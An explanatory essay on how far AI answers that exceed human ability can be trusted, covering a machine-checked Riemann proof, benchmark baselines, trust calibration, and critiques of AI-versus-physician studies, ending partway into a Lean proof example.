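# Can AI systems be trusted with reasoning and decisions that exceed human performance?

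## What it means to outperform people, and what it means to trust the result

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now outperform people at a growing number of intellectual tasks. In 1997 the chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. In July 2026 AI systems earned perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. That year they also began to settle research problems that professionals had failed to solve for generations. People who use such systems get answers they could not have produced and often cannot check. Whether they have good reason to act on those answers depends on the kind of question they asked and on what they know about the system.

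### The Riemann proof

The Riemann hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude, the company's language model. He published it as about 17 million lines of Lean code, without a paper that people could read. Lean is a proof checker that accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from the rules. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified both the statement and the proof as correct (Mathlib is Lean's shared library of mathematics).

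In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, the number theorist Michael Rubinstein (2026) reports running his own checks of the proof on the University of Waterloo's computers. All 175,187 files compiled, and a second, independently written checker also found no errors. He also began writing a guide to the argument with help from three AI systems. The 22 November draft, which is 265 pages long, derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality and reduces that inequality to thirteen further hypotheses, none of which he proves outright. Rubinstein could therefore be about as sure as anyone ever is that a theorem is true, although he could not yet write out why it is true.

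Mathematicians have mixed feelings about this position. Benjamin Friedman had described it a week earlier in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), writing about a batch of results from OpenAI. He believes what Lean has verified, but calls this "basically an appeal to authority" until he has studied the argument himself. The position is not entirely new. Humans proved the classification of finite simple groups over tens of thousands of pages, and according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, no human had fully understood it.

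Checking the result was easier in *Claude's Cycles*, by the computer scientist Donald Knuth (2026). Knuth had spent several weeks on a puzzle about a network of m³ points with three one-way links leaving each point. The task is to split the links into three round trips that each visit every point once, for every m above 2. His friend Filip Stappers gave the puzzle to Claude Opus 4.6, which found a rule for odd m in about an hour. The rule fits in a few lines of code, and it worked when Stappers ran it for every odd m from 3 to 101. Knuth had not found the rule himself, but he was able to prove by hand that it always works.

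### Better than whom, at what?

A claim of superhuman performance means that a system scored better than a particular group of people on a given task, by a given measure. The claim is hard to evaluate if the group, task or measure is missing. The people in the comparison and the conditions they worked under make up the human baseline.

Chess is a clear case of superhuman performance because the best programs outperform both an average player and the champion. *Superhuman isn't well specified* gives Elo ratings of about 1500 for an average serious player, 2837 for the best human and 3700 for the best programs. Under the Elo system, the weaker side's expected share of the points is 1/(1 + 10^(d/400)), where d is the gap between the two ratings and a draw counts as half a point. The gap between the best human and the best programs is 863, so the best human would take about 0.7 points from a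 hundred games against them.

Whether an AI system outperforms people usually depends on which people it is compared with. CheXNet, a 2017 program for spotting pneumonia on X-rays, beat three of the four radiologists in its study. That also put it ahead of 99% of all people, since fewer than 1% are radiologists. A team of specialists, or one specialist with good software, would be a harder baseline than a specialist working alone.

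The task needs to be specified just as carefully. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 beat a top professional team, but only with a restricted set of characters to choose from. A system might be better than any human at persuading strangers to give five dollars to charity and worse than most at talking a friend into rehab. Performance can be uneven even in board games, where some very strong Go programs lose to odd tricks that would not fool a person.

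Most test scores have no natural unit. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* contrasts them with temperature, where each degree is the same amount hotter. One more point on a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) may reflect a giant leap in ability or hardly any. *What AI scores (while we can still keep score)* tries to avoid this problem by measuring how rare a score is among people. About one American contestant every two years gets a perfect score at the Mathematical Olympiad, or roughly 1 in 8 million Americans born in a given year. On the bell curve used for IQ, that rarity corresponds to 177, so an AI with a perfect score gets a "Math-IQ" of at least 177. The arithmetic is correct, but a perfect score can't distinguish a system that barely solved the last problem from one that solved them all easily. The Math-IQ also measures how rare such people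 are, not how much better they are at mathematics.

Finally, comparisons between AI and people also depend on the resources each side uses. OpenAI's model o3 scored 87.5% on ARC-AGI, a set of visual logic puzzles, while ordinary paid online workers average about 64%. But OpenAI had o3 attempt each puzzle 1,024 times, at a cost of about $3,000 per puzzle, compared with about $5 for a person. Those prices are now out of date, but the comparison is still difficult because if one side gets a thousand attempts and the other gets one, the score reflects spending as well as ability. Whether that matters depends on the use. Someone who wants a single proof of the Riemann hypothesis would accept a high cost per answer, but someone who needs ten thousand tax returns done would not.

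### Trust, reliance and calibration

Suppose the comparison is sound and the system really is better. It still doesn't follow that people trust it, or that they should.

Psychologists mostly define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to what another party does, according to Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*. Trust in this sense is a person's attitude, while trustworthiness is whatever makes the system worth trusting. People also form impressions of a system's trustworthiness, which can be too favourable or too unfavourable. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on a system's output, whatever one feels or believes about the system.

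People's stated trust in AI can differ from how they act on its advice. Everett and colleagues cite research in which people say they trust an AI system and then don't use it. They also cite a cross-cultural study in which participants reported less trust in AI moral advisers than in human ones, but shifted their own judgments about equally after advice from either. Survey responses to "Do you trust ChatGPT?" are therefore weak evidence about what people do with its answers.

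Some philosophers hold that nobody can trust an AI, because trust requires good will in the trusted party, or at least a capacity to honour commitments. On this view, people can only rely on an AI, as they rely on a chair. The distinction matters little for Rubinstein, whose reasons for using the theorem in his next paper are the same whether we call it trust or reliance. It matters more where a system could be competent and still mislead. Everett and colleagues separate trust in performance from moral trust, which concerns whether a system is ethical and sincere. A high test score is evidence only about performance.

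Calibrated trust rises and falls with the system's reliability on the task at hand. Overreliance is accepting the system's wrong answers, and underreliance is rejecting its right ones. Suppose a system answers 100 questions and gets 90 right. A person who accepts every answer overrelies ten times and never underrelies. A warier person who can't tell right answers from wrong ones and rejects 20 at random will, on average, lose 18 right answers to avoid 2 wrong ones. Wariness helps only when it is directed at the mistakes, which requires some ability to check the answers.

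"Calibration" on its own describes stated probabilities, not trust. A forecaster is well calibrated if, of all the things they call 70% likely, about 70% happen. This is useful, but a forecaster can be well calibrated and know very little. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. A well-calibrated system also doesn't guarantee calibrated trust, since its users may treat "70%" as a promise.

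### Questions sorted by how people can check the answers

Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, point out that calibrated trust presupposes somebody who can judge whether the system's outputs are correct. They imagine a hiker at a fork in the trail, in fog, with a thunderstorm coming. An AI tool recommends the left path because it is shorter. The hiker takes it, finds no trees to shelter under, slips on the wet ground and injures their head. Anyone with a map can confirm that the left path is shorter, but it is hard to judge whether the hiker trusted the tool too much, because nobody can observe what would have happened on the right-hand path.

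How much anyone can learn about a system's reliability depends, then, on when the truth about its answers becomes available, if it ever does.

People can check some answers immediately. A proof is the best example because it includes the evidence for its claim, and a checker can go through it the same day. The solution to Knuth's puzzle is another example.

People have to wait to check other answers. A forecast of next year's inflation, for example, can't be checked until the year is over. By the time enough forecasts have come due to judge a system, its developer may have replaced it, and people will already have made the decisions that depended on the forecasts.

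Some answers can never be checked directly. If a government asks an AI which of two policies is better, it will adopt one and see how that goes, but it will never see how the other would have gone. Trials across many similar cases, or contradictions among the system's own answers, can provide indirect evidence, but neither can establish which policy was better in this particular case.

The sorting applies to questions rather than subjects. In economics, people can score forecasts but not answers to "would the other interest rate have been better?" Benk and Sokol would go further. In many real decisions, people have not settled what they want, and an adviser's suggestions can change what they want, so the standard for judging the advice shifts as the adviser gives it. For such decisions, they argue, "how much should I trust the tool?" is too narrow a question.

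### Would anyone notice?

David Manheim, in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, argues that people will often fail to notice when systems become far better than the best humans, because they grade the systems against human performance. He imagines designing a test for chess programs in 1970, when Mac Hack VI could win some tournaments but was much weaker than a grandmaster. The obvious test would have been to have grandmasters grade the program's moves. This would have worked for decades, but it would have begun to fail in the late 1990s, because the moves grandmasters favour are not always the ones that win. Ten years later, the grades would have been meaningless.

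Chess programs can be ranked by having them play one another, so nobody has to grade their moves. Manheim says this is how people know that chess programs did not pull far ahead of the best humans until about a decade after Deep Blue. If A takes 64% of the points from B, and B takes 64% from C, the Elo formula predicts that A will take 76% from C, but actual results may differ. Programs also have to play humans occasionally to keep their ratings comparable with human ratings. These are small flaws in the ranking, because a grandmaster who thinks a program's move is a blunder can play on from that position against the program, and will lose.

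In most fields, a tester collects questions, has experts write the answers, and counts how often the system agrees. Suppose there are 100 yes-or-no questions and the experts are wrong about 10 of them. A system that gets all 100 right will score 90, while one that has learned to repeat the experts' mistakes will score 100. So near the top of the scale, the test rewards agreeing with the experts over being right.

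Manheim's examples are not equally strong. In one, an AI detects a cancer that no radiologist can see yet, and is marked wrong. He concedes that the patient's later illness would reveal the truth if somebody went back and looked, which he thinks unlikely, so the obstacle is effort and money. Another example is self-driving cars, which he counts as already safer than human drivers. Because they must keep to the speed limit, nobody finds out whether they would still be safer at much higher speeds. The obstacle there is what people are willing to try. His treatment example is stronger. An AI recommends a drug that every doctor would advise against, the doctors refuse, and the patient never takes it. No outcome shows who was right, and the refusal is recorded as a sensible correction of a faulty system. Here his argument seems correct, at least for single decisions. Somebody could run a trial,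 but they would first have to take the strange recommendation seriously enough to test it on people.

Manheim expected mathematics to be an exception, because people would notice a system that could rigorously prove things humans cannot, and the Riemann proof supports his view.

### Letting the machine set the exam

*Measuring ASI*, an essay from February 2026, proposes a way to test AI beyond the limits of human ability. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, an AI far smarter than humans.) The AI writes an exam for people. The AI passes if human experts cannot answer the questions, even with all their usual tools, including other language models; people can verify and easily understand the answers once they see them; and the AI has the answer key.

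The first three conditions are too easy to meet. Anyone with a laptop can multiply two enormous prime numbers and challenge others to find the factors. Nobody will find them, but anyone can quickly check them once they are revealed. This shows only that the person who set the problem kept a secret. The essay's author noticed the gap within days and added a fourth condition, that the AI must be able to solve its own test without the key. A reader suggested that a different AI, or a fresh copy of the same one, should have to solve it. That version seems better because the examiners can withhold the key from the copy.

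The author tried the idea on two models of the time, and both resorted to secrets. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a 20-word sentence with a set Scrabble score and asked humanity to guess the sentence. Claude Opus 4.6 listed ten words that supposedly followed a hidden rule, began to reveal the rule, and found that the first word broke it.

Mathematics has since supplied better candidates. *What AI scores* cites the Jacobian conjecture, an old claim about when polynomial maps can be reversed, which an AI disproved. It was a clean question to pose and hard to answer, and the answer is easy to verify. The Riemann proof fits less well because, although people can verify it by machine, its 17 million lines are not easily understood. Both questions came from humans, which is arguably an advantage. If an AI invents a problem and no expert has solved it within a few days, it may be too hard for humans, or experts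 may not have had time to work on it. That doubt didn't arise with the Riemann hypothesis, which people had tried and failed to prove for more than 160 years.

So the proposal can work, in that a system could prove itself beyond human reach on some question. But this only shows the system at its best, which is a poor guide to its next answer. After Claude solved Knuth's puzzle for odd m, Stappers asked it to try the even case. It got stuck, and eventually could no longer even write and run its test programs correctly.

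It also needs answers that people recognise as right when they see them, so it can be used only in the fields that Manheim had already exempted. Other proposals do without human examiners. King's College London's *New study introduces a test for artificial superintelligence* (2025) describes SuperARC, a benchmark based on data compression and finding the most likely explanation, which its designers intend to be free of human-centred assumptions. Even after a high score, it would take much more argument to show that a finance minister had reason to follow the system's advice on pensions. If the minister asks which of two pension reforms is better, the system can answer immediately, but the minister will have nothing to check the answer against.

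## How AI systems are compared with human experts

Researchers usually test whether an AI system outperforms experts by giving both the same problems. They choose the cases, recruit the experts, set the conditions, have the answers graded by someone who doesn't know who wrote them, and compare the scores. A poor choice at any of these steps can shift the result by more than the real difference in performance.

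Some of the most careful comparisons come from medicine, where doctors have argued over them in detail. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026), published in Science in April, compared OpenAI's o1 models with physicians in six experiments. The first five used written cases and o1-preview, an early version of the model. The sixth used the records of real emergency patients and the finished o1.

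| Cases | Task | o1 models | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| 143 published case conferences from the New England Journal of Medicine | List the possible diagnoses | Right diagnosis on the list in 78.3% | Lower, on the 101 cases with physician scores |
| 20 teaching cases, in four stages each | Write up the reasoning | Perfect marks on 78 of 80 write-ups | Senior doctors 28 of 80, trainees 16 of 72 |
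| 5 "Grey Matters" cases | Decide what to do next for the patient | Median score 89% | 34%, or 41% with GPT-4's help |
| 6 unreleased "landmark" cases | Diagnose and give reasons | Median score 97% | 74%, or 76% with GPT-4's help |
| 5 primary care cases | Estimate the chance of disease before and after a test | Slightly better than GPT-4 overall | 553 clinicians, whose estimates varied much more |
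| 76 emergency patients | List up to five diagnoses at three stages | 67.1% rising to 81.6% | 50.0–55.3% rising to 69.7–78.9% |

The o1 models did not clearly outperform doctors on every measure. With only six landmark cases, their lead over doctors working without AI fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055). On the teaching cases, o1-preview did not name a significantly larger share of "cannot-miss" diagnoses, the dangerous conditions that a doctor has to consider, than the doctors did. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), the preprint of the same article, claimed superhuman performance in every experiment. The version in *Science* dropped the word "superhuman" and listed these two results among the study's limitations.

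### Seventy-six emergency patients

The emergency experiment is the strongest of the six because the doctors and the model worked on the same patients for the same study. According to the preprint, the team randomly picked 80 patients who arrived at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston over two weeks and were later admitted to a general medical ward or intensive care. The results in Science cover 76 patients.

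Two attending physicians (fully qualified senior doctors), o1 and OpenAI's GPT-4o each listed up to five diagnoses per patient at three stages, reading the same text from the patient's record. At triage, the record contained little more than age, sex, the main complaint, a nurse's note and vital signs. The emergency doctor's evaluation added examination findings, laboratory results and imaging reports. Admission added notes from the team taking over the patient.

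Two other physicians read each patient's whole record, including follow-up visits, to establish the correct diagnosis, and then graded the lists. A separate language model had put every list into the same format and spelled out the abbreviations so that style would not reveal the author. The blinding was good but not perfect. One grader answered "can't tell" for 83.6% of the lists and correctly identified the source of 15.2%. If both figures are shares of all the lists, that grader guessed on about one list in six and was right roughly nine times out of ten. The other grader almost never guessed.

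A list counted as a success if it contained the exact diagnosis or something very close to it, in any position.

| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| After the emergency doctor's evaluation | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

At triage, o1 succeeded with 51 of the 76 patients, while the two doctors succeeded with 42 and 38. At admission, o1 succeeded with 62 and the doctors with 60 and 53. Brodeur and colleagues found statistically significant differences at the first two stages but not at admission.

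### Choosing the cases

Every patient in this experiment was admitted to hospital. Doctors at triage don't yet know who will be admitted, so they would also use o1 for patients who turn out to need only a prescription, and the experiment gives no success rate for those patients. It also covers only one hospital. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* (2026), Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield adds that there is no analysis of where the model fails. Its average performance could look the same even if its errors were concentrated among elderly patients or people who don't speak English.

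Case selection matters even more in a second large comparison. *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues, 2026) describes MIRA, an AI agent that works inside a simulated hospital record system. MIRA questions a patient, orders tests, makes a diagnosis and prescribes treatment. It diagnosed 87.8% of 311 cases correctly. Four board-certified physicians were correct 78.1% of the time, and a mixed group of six, mostly trainees, was correct 71.1% of the time.

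The cases came from MIMIC-IV, a research database of patients from the same Boston hospital, and each patient had one of eight conditions, such as appendicitis or pneumonia. The team kept only patients whose diagnosis in the emergency department corresponded to their diagnosis at discharge. This sensibly excluded cases that nobody could have solved on the first day, but it also excluded patients whom the emergency doctors misdiagnosed, who most need a second opinion. MIRA may do well on those patients too, but the test didn't include them.

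A test can also mislead if the test cases or their answers were in the model's training data, a problem researchers call contamination. The New England Journal cases are an obvious risk because the journal publishes them with their solutions. Brodeur and colleagues therefore compared o1-preview's results on cases from before and after the date when its training data ended. The model had the right diagnosis on its list in 79.8% of the earlier cases and 73.5% of the later ones, a difference they report as not significant (p = 0.59).

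That is less reassuring than it sounds. Judging by the percentages, there were 109 earlier cases and only 34 later ones. With so few, the 95% margin of error on the 6-point gap is about 17 points either way, so the data are consistent with both no memorisation and memorisation that added 20 points to the score on the older cases. The landmark cases are a better safeguard because nobody has ever released them, but there are only six. The emergency records are even better because they were private, recent and reasonably numerous, and o1 still came out ahead on them.

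Ferber and colleagues cannot rule out contamination either, because any researcher who registers can get MIMIC-IV and the companies behind the underlying models do not disclose their training data. Ferber's team thinks overlap is unlikely but suggests treating MIRA's score as a possible upper bound. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) proposes that where regulators rely on test scores, developers should have to disclose whether anyone checked the test for contamination, who wrote the hardest questions and how much they were paid, and when the test was last updated. Questions still in use could stay secret, which is sensible because publishing them would contaminate the next model.

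### Recruiting the people

In You Can Know Things' *Did AI really beat ER doctors at ER triage?*, Kristen Panthagani, an emergency medicine resident, pointed out that the Science article compared o1 with two internal medicine specialists, not with emergency doctors. Internists usually take over once a patient is admitted. The two specialists did clearly worse than o1 at the two stages that emergency doctors handle, but one nearly matched it at the stage that internists handle. Many news stories had reported that AI beat emergency doctors, and NPR and TechCrunch later changed their headlines.

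The study also compared o1 with only two doctors. The results from 76 patients give a fair idea of how these two compare with o1, but they provide little evidence about doctors in general, because another pair might have done much better or worse. At admission, the two doctors' scores differed by 9 points, while o1 led the better one by less than 3.

The other five experiments had many more physicians, but took their scores from earlier studies. Allen Li (2026), in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, a critique he also submitted to Science as an eLetter, objects that such comparisons do not separate the difference between AI and doctors from differences in date and graders. The doctors for the Grey Matters cases came from a trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2025), *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*,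 which tested 92 physicians between November 2023 and April 2024. New graders marked o1-preview's answers. Li goes too far when he says that the earlier physicians answered different cases, since they had the same vignettes, but he is right about the graders. If the new graders were more generous than the original ones, an unknown part of the 55-point gap between o1-preview and unaided doctors comes from the marking.

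*TasteVal* (2026), which tests how well AI systems design research experiments, uses a more demanding human baseline. It recruited 24 researchers with direct experience of the tasks, from places such as Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and paid each to read about the topic for 4 to 16 hours before starting. At least two experts attempted each task, with the same computing budget, time limit and AI coding assistant as the system being tested. The baseline is the best human attempt on each task.

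Matching the experts' best attempt is much harder than matching their average. If an AI and two experts are equally good and each makes one attempt, the better of the experts' two attempts will beat the AI's two times out of three. An AI that only matches the best-attempt baseline is therefore better than a typical expert from the group.

Other papers recommend a broader sample of people instead of a more skilled one. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends a demographically representative group of adults who have at least finished secondary school. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, go further and try to use the world's population as the baseline. They rate a question's difficulty as −log_B(p), where p is the share of that population who would answer it correctly and B is a base they fit to the data. If B is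 10, a question that one person in a hundred can answer has difficulty 2. Nobody has tested a sample of the whole world, so they ask a language model to estimate p from the scores of the people who did take the test. They checked estimates of this kind against real subgroups and report small errors for their best method, but it is still odd to have an AI estimate most of the human baseline that AI systems are compared with.

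These baselines serve different purposes. For someone deciding whether to rely on a system, the useful comparison is with whoever they would otherwise ask. A patient in a city hospital would see a specialist, while a patient two hours from the nearest clinic might see nobody. At a minimum, readers need to know who the humans were. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI systems' chemical and biological abilities, calls for developers to state how many people took part, their qualifications, how the developers recruited them, what resources they had, and how their test differed from the AI's. Romero and colleagues cite a review which found that AI research often uses small convenience samples and omits margins of error.

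### Fixing the conditions

The obvious way to compare AI systems with human experts is to test both under the same conditions. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* calls for the same instructions, answer format and tools. Conditions can be matched in many ways, and the choice can determine which side performs better.

*Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* (Liévin, Palepu and colleagues, 2026) studies AMIE, a Google system for managing patients over several visits. In one part of the study, AMIE and primary care physicians answered multiple-choice questions about medicines, first without reference material and then with it.

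| Questions | AMIE, from memory | Physicians, from memory | AMIE, with references | Physicians, with references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | 52.8% | 46.5% | 73.8% | 67.4% |
| Harder | 50.6% | 41.5% | 57.9% | 47.8% |

On the easier questions, physicians with references beat AMIE without them by a wide margin. On the harder ones, AMIE did better from memory than physicians did with the relevant drug labels. Doctors can look things up at work, so the comparison with references is more relevant to patients. That comparison may slightly favor AMIE, because the team selected questions that Google's Gemini model could answer correctly only after seeing the drug label, and AMIE runs on a version of Gemini. The same selection makes the questions harder for AMIE to answer from memory.

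Identical conditions can also suit one side better. In the MIRA study, the system could order any of 246 separate laboratory tests, but not the ready-made bundles that doctors normally use. Ferber and colleagues say the physicians worked under the same conditions. Having to order thirty tests one at a time will tempt a person to stop early, but it doesn't hinder a program. The board-certified physicians requested 28.3% of the blood tests that the real patients had received, and MIRA requested 51.1%. This difference may explain some of MIRA's lead in diagnosis. The advantage would be real in a hospital with the same clumsy software, but smaller elsewhere.

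Working from text also favors language models. Panthagani notes that the emergency staff had already interviewed and examined the patients, chosen the tests and written everything down before o1 started. Adam Rodman, a senior author of the Science article, agrees in Narang (2026), *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?*, that the models are good at combining information a physician has already gathered, but poor at much of the gathering. AMIE talked to its patients, but they were actors typing into a chat window. The 21 physicians it was compared with worked in Canada and India, and the graders judged both AMIE and the physicians largely against British guidelines, which the physicians could consult but did not use every day.

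### Grading the answers

Li objects mainly to the marking scheme for the Grey Matters cases. One question, on how to investigate a patient's unexplained weight loss, offers 19 points across 22 items. An abdominal scan earns one point, and so does asking whether the patient can afford food. Unnecessary tests lose no points, so a model that lists as many items as it can will outscore a doctor who orders the four tests that matter. He found a similar problem in the New England Journal cases. For a patient who had Crohn's disease, o1-preview proposed more than 30 tests, including a bone marrow biopsy, and the graders marked the plan "helpful".

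The objection that longer answers can earn more points is sound, but length probably doesn't explain the whole gap. On the Grey Matters cases, GPT-4 alone scored 42%, about the same as doctors using it, while o1-preview scored 89% under the same scheme. Chatbots of GPT-4's generation already wrote fairly long answers, so o1-preview either chose better items or wrote much longer lists. The published scores don't distinguish between these explanations.

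A marking scheme can also understate what AI systems can do. *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 language models, including o1, on 29 published cases with "select all that apply" questions. A model got full credit only if it selected every correct option and no incorrect ones. On questions about the possible diagnoses, the models often failed more than 80% of the time. A press release from the hospital group Mass General Brigham, *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities* (2026), described this as a failure to produce "an appropriate differential diagnosis", meaning a suitable list of possible diagnoses.

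The rule is harsh. If a model judges each of a question's eight options correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others, it will get all eight right with probability 0.8^8, or about 17%, and so fail 83% of the time. The models' overall accuracy in the same study was between 81% and 90%, and their accuracy on diagnosis lists was only about 8 percentage points below their accuracy on choosing tests. These figures are hard to reconcile with an 80% failure rate unless partly correct answers earned credit in one measure and none in the other.

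Rao and colleagues conclude that the models settle on a single answer too early. The failure rate alone can't support this, because a list fails whether it has one diagnosis too many or one too few. They also left optional reasoning settings off, and they had no human comparison group, so it is unknown how often doctors would fail under the same rule. Both Rao's team and Brodeur's team called their results a measure of clinical reasoning, but Brodeur's team credited a list that contained the right answer anywhere, while Rao's team required the whole list to be correct.

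When there is no answer key, experts must judge quality directly. In the main AMIE experiment, actors played patients in 100 scenarios with three visits each, and specialists rated the treatment plans without knowing who had written them. They considered AMIE's overall plan appropriate in 95% of first visits, compared with 72% for the physicians. According to The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies* (2026), Julie Jacko of the University of Edinburgh noted that many of AMIE's advantages came more from the precision and completeness of its plans than from clear differences in medical correctness. A plan that names the drug, the dose and the date of the next visit is more useful than a vague one, but it also looks more competent, so raters may reward the appearance of competence as well as the usefulness.

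Comparisons between AI systems and human experts are more useful when they score each quality separately. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) had 45 scientists rate human and AI reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. The AI reviewers raised significant problems more often than even the best human referee of a paper, but more of their points were incorrect. GPT-5.2 still scored higher than the top-rated human on an overall measure. An editor might prefer GPT-5.2 if they can check each of its points, and the human referee otherwise.

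### When the answer key is wrong

Most grading depends on a reference answer, which graders treat as correct. If experts wrote the reference answers and got 10% of them wrong, a perfect system scores only 90%. People who share the experts' mistakes can score higher, even if they also make other mistakes.

Errors in the reference answers can make human experts appear to outperform a perfect AI system. Suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no cases, the reference answer is wrong for 100 of them, and a panel of doctors is actually right in 880. The doctors trained at the same schools as the people who wrote the reference answers, and both groups get the same 80 cases wrong. The panel earns 860 points on the 900 cases with correct reference answers, and another 80 for giving the same wrong answers as the reference. It therefore scores 94%, while a system that made no mistakes would score 90% because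 it would be marked wrong on the 100 cases with incorrect reference answers.

If a system's errors are independent of the errors in the answer key, its expected score on yes-or-no questions is a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e, where a is its true accuracy and e is the share of wrong answers in the key. With e at 10%, a system that is right 95% of the time has an expected score of 86%. So a system that scores 86% when doctors score 94% may be less accurate than they are, or it may be more accurate but share fewer of the key's errors. An AI that learned from doctors' writing may also share their errors, in which case the flawed key would inflate its score too.

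How much this matters depends on where the reference answers come from. In the emergency experiment, the physicians who settled the diagnoses could see everything that happened afterwards, so they had much better information than o1 or the doctors it was compared with. Their answers are not perfect, but any mistakes they shared with fellow internists would have helped the doctors, and o1 still did better. Forecasting contests rely even less on expert judgment, because events supply the answers. The Grey Matters cases, however, were marked against a consensus of 25 physicians about what to do next, so a model with a better idea than all 25 would have earned no points for it.

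MIRA's reference answers are the hospital's diagnoses, which may contain errors. Both MIRA and the physicians did worse on pneumonia and urinary infections, perhaps because these are harder to diagnose and perhaps because the hospital's diagnoses of them are less reliable. A physician reviewed 90 random cases and agreed with the hospital's diagnosis every time. The error rate could still be as high as about 3%, or higher if the reviewer was more inclined to confirm a diagnosis than to reject it.

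### Which results hold up

Li considers the emergency experiment well designed and reads it as showing that AI's advantage shrinks as information accumulates. o1 led the first physician by 9 patients at triage, 8 after the emergency evaluation and 2 at admission. It led the second by 13, 15 and 9. The lead changed little between triage and the emergency evaluation and dropped only at admission, so it did not shrink steadily.

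The drop has at least three possible explanations. Li's is that a wide-ranging list helps most when little information is available. Panthagani's would be that the internists were by then working within their own specialty. A third is that the record now included the admitting team's assessment of the patient, so everyone could read what other doctors thought was wrong. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. It also doesn't show that o1 and the doctors were equal at admission, as Li says, because 76 patients are too few to detect a small difference.

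His critique most weakens the most widely circulated figure, 89% against 34% on the Grey Matters cases. o1-preview may well be better than doctors at such cases, but the size of that gap is too unreliable to quote. The result from the New England Journal cases withstands the critique better. On the 101 cases with physician scores, o1-preview also did better when only its first suggestion counted, so a longer list of suggestions can't explain that lead. Contamination and the use of older physician scores still could.

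The emergency results at the first two stages hold up almost entirely, because everyone was limited to five diagnoses, worked from the same text and faced the same graders. (The 67.1% is the share of patients for whom the right diagnosis was anywhere on o1's list, although Li describes it as the share for whom o1 put that diagnosis first.) In the previous section's terms, o1 was superhuman compared with two internists at listing plausible diagnoses from the early notes of patients whom one Boston hospital later admitted. Panthagani would rather know how often o1 misses something deadly, because an emergency doctor's list should favour a possible heart attack over probable heartburn. The closest evidence is the count of cannot-miss diagnoses in the teaching cases, where o1-preview and the doctors did about equally well. Trials would be needed to show whether patients live longer when their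 doctors see such a list.

All these systems were old by the time the results appeared, because new models come out faster than careful studies can be completed. o1 dates from 2024, and The Decoder reports that MIRA ran on GPT-4o and o1-preview, and AMIE on Gemini 1.5 Flash. Findings that a model beat doctors therefore probably understate what current models can do on the same task, while findings of failure, like those of Rao and colleagues, may no longer apply.

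### Judging finished work

Some comparisons use real work instead of test cases. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do, and counted how often the agent's work was at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025, the best agent matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

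This kind of test avoids several of the problems with medical cases. The projects are real work, the professional did them as an ordinary job under normal conditions, and there is no answer key. But people still have to judge which result is better, so a system gets no credit for strengths the judges don't recognise.

A score of 100% would mean that the agent's work was never worse than the professional's, which no equally skilled human could achieve. A second freelancer of the same ability would score about 50%, or somewhat more because ties count in their favour, so by that standard 41.3% is fairly close to parity with the professionals. It is also an average over very different projects. An agent could reach it by being slightly worse than people at everything, or by matching them on eight kinds of project in ten and being useless at the rest, so the average doesn't show how well an agent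 would do on a particular project.

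## Proofs that a machine can check

An average score is weak evidence that any single answer is correct. For some questions this doesn't matter, because people can check the answer itself, which may take far less work than finding it.

The number 8,051 is the product of two primes. Finding them by trying 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on takes 23 attempts, while checking the answer, 83 × 97, takes one multiplication. This gap grows quickly with the size of the numbers, until finding the factors is impractical but checking them is still easy. The check is just as reliable when the factors come from a liar or from a program that nobody understands.

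Some answers don't come with evidence of this kind. In the logic problem 3-SAT, the input is a list of conditions, each involving three on-off switches, and the task is to find out whether some setting of the switches meets them all. If an AI answers yes and supplies a setting, anyone can check it against each condition. If it answers no, there is no setting to inspect, so the user has to repeat the search or ask for a proof, and nobody knows how to give a short proof for every "no".

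The P versus NP question is whether every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the theorist Lance Fortnow points out that if the answer is yes, computers could in theory efficiently find a proof of any theorem whose formal proof is not too long. The question is still open, but AI systems have begun to find such proofs.

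### How a proof checker works

Mathematicians skip the steps in a proof that any colleague could fill in, but a proof checker needs every step. Someone writes the theorem in a formal language and builds the proof from steps that the language's rules permit. The checker, which is a program, then accepts or rejects the proof. *Lean (proof assistant)*, an encyclopedia article, gives a short example, which proves that if p and q are both true, then q and p are both true.

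```
theorem and_swap (p q : Prop) : p ∧ q → q ∧ p := by
  intro h
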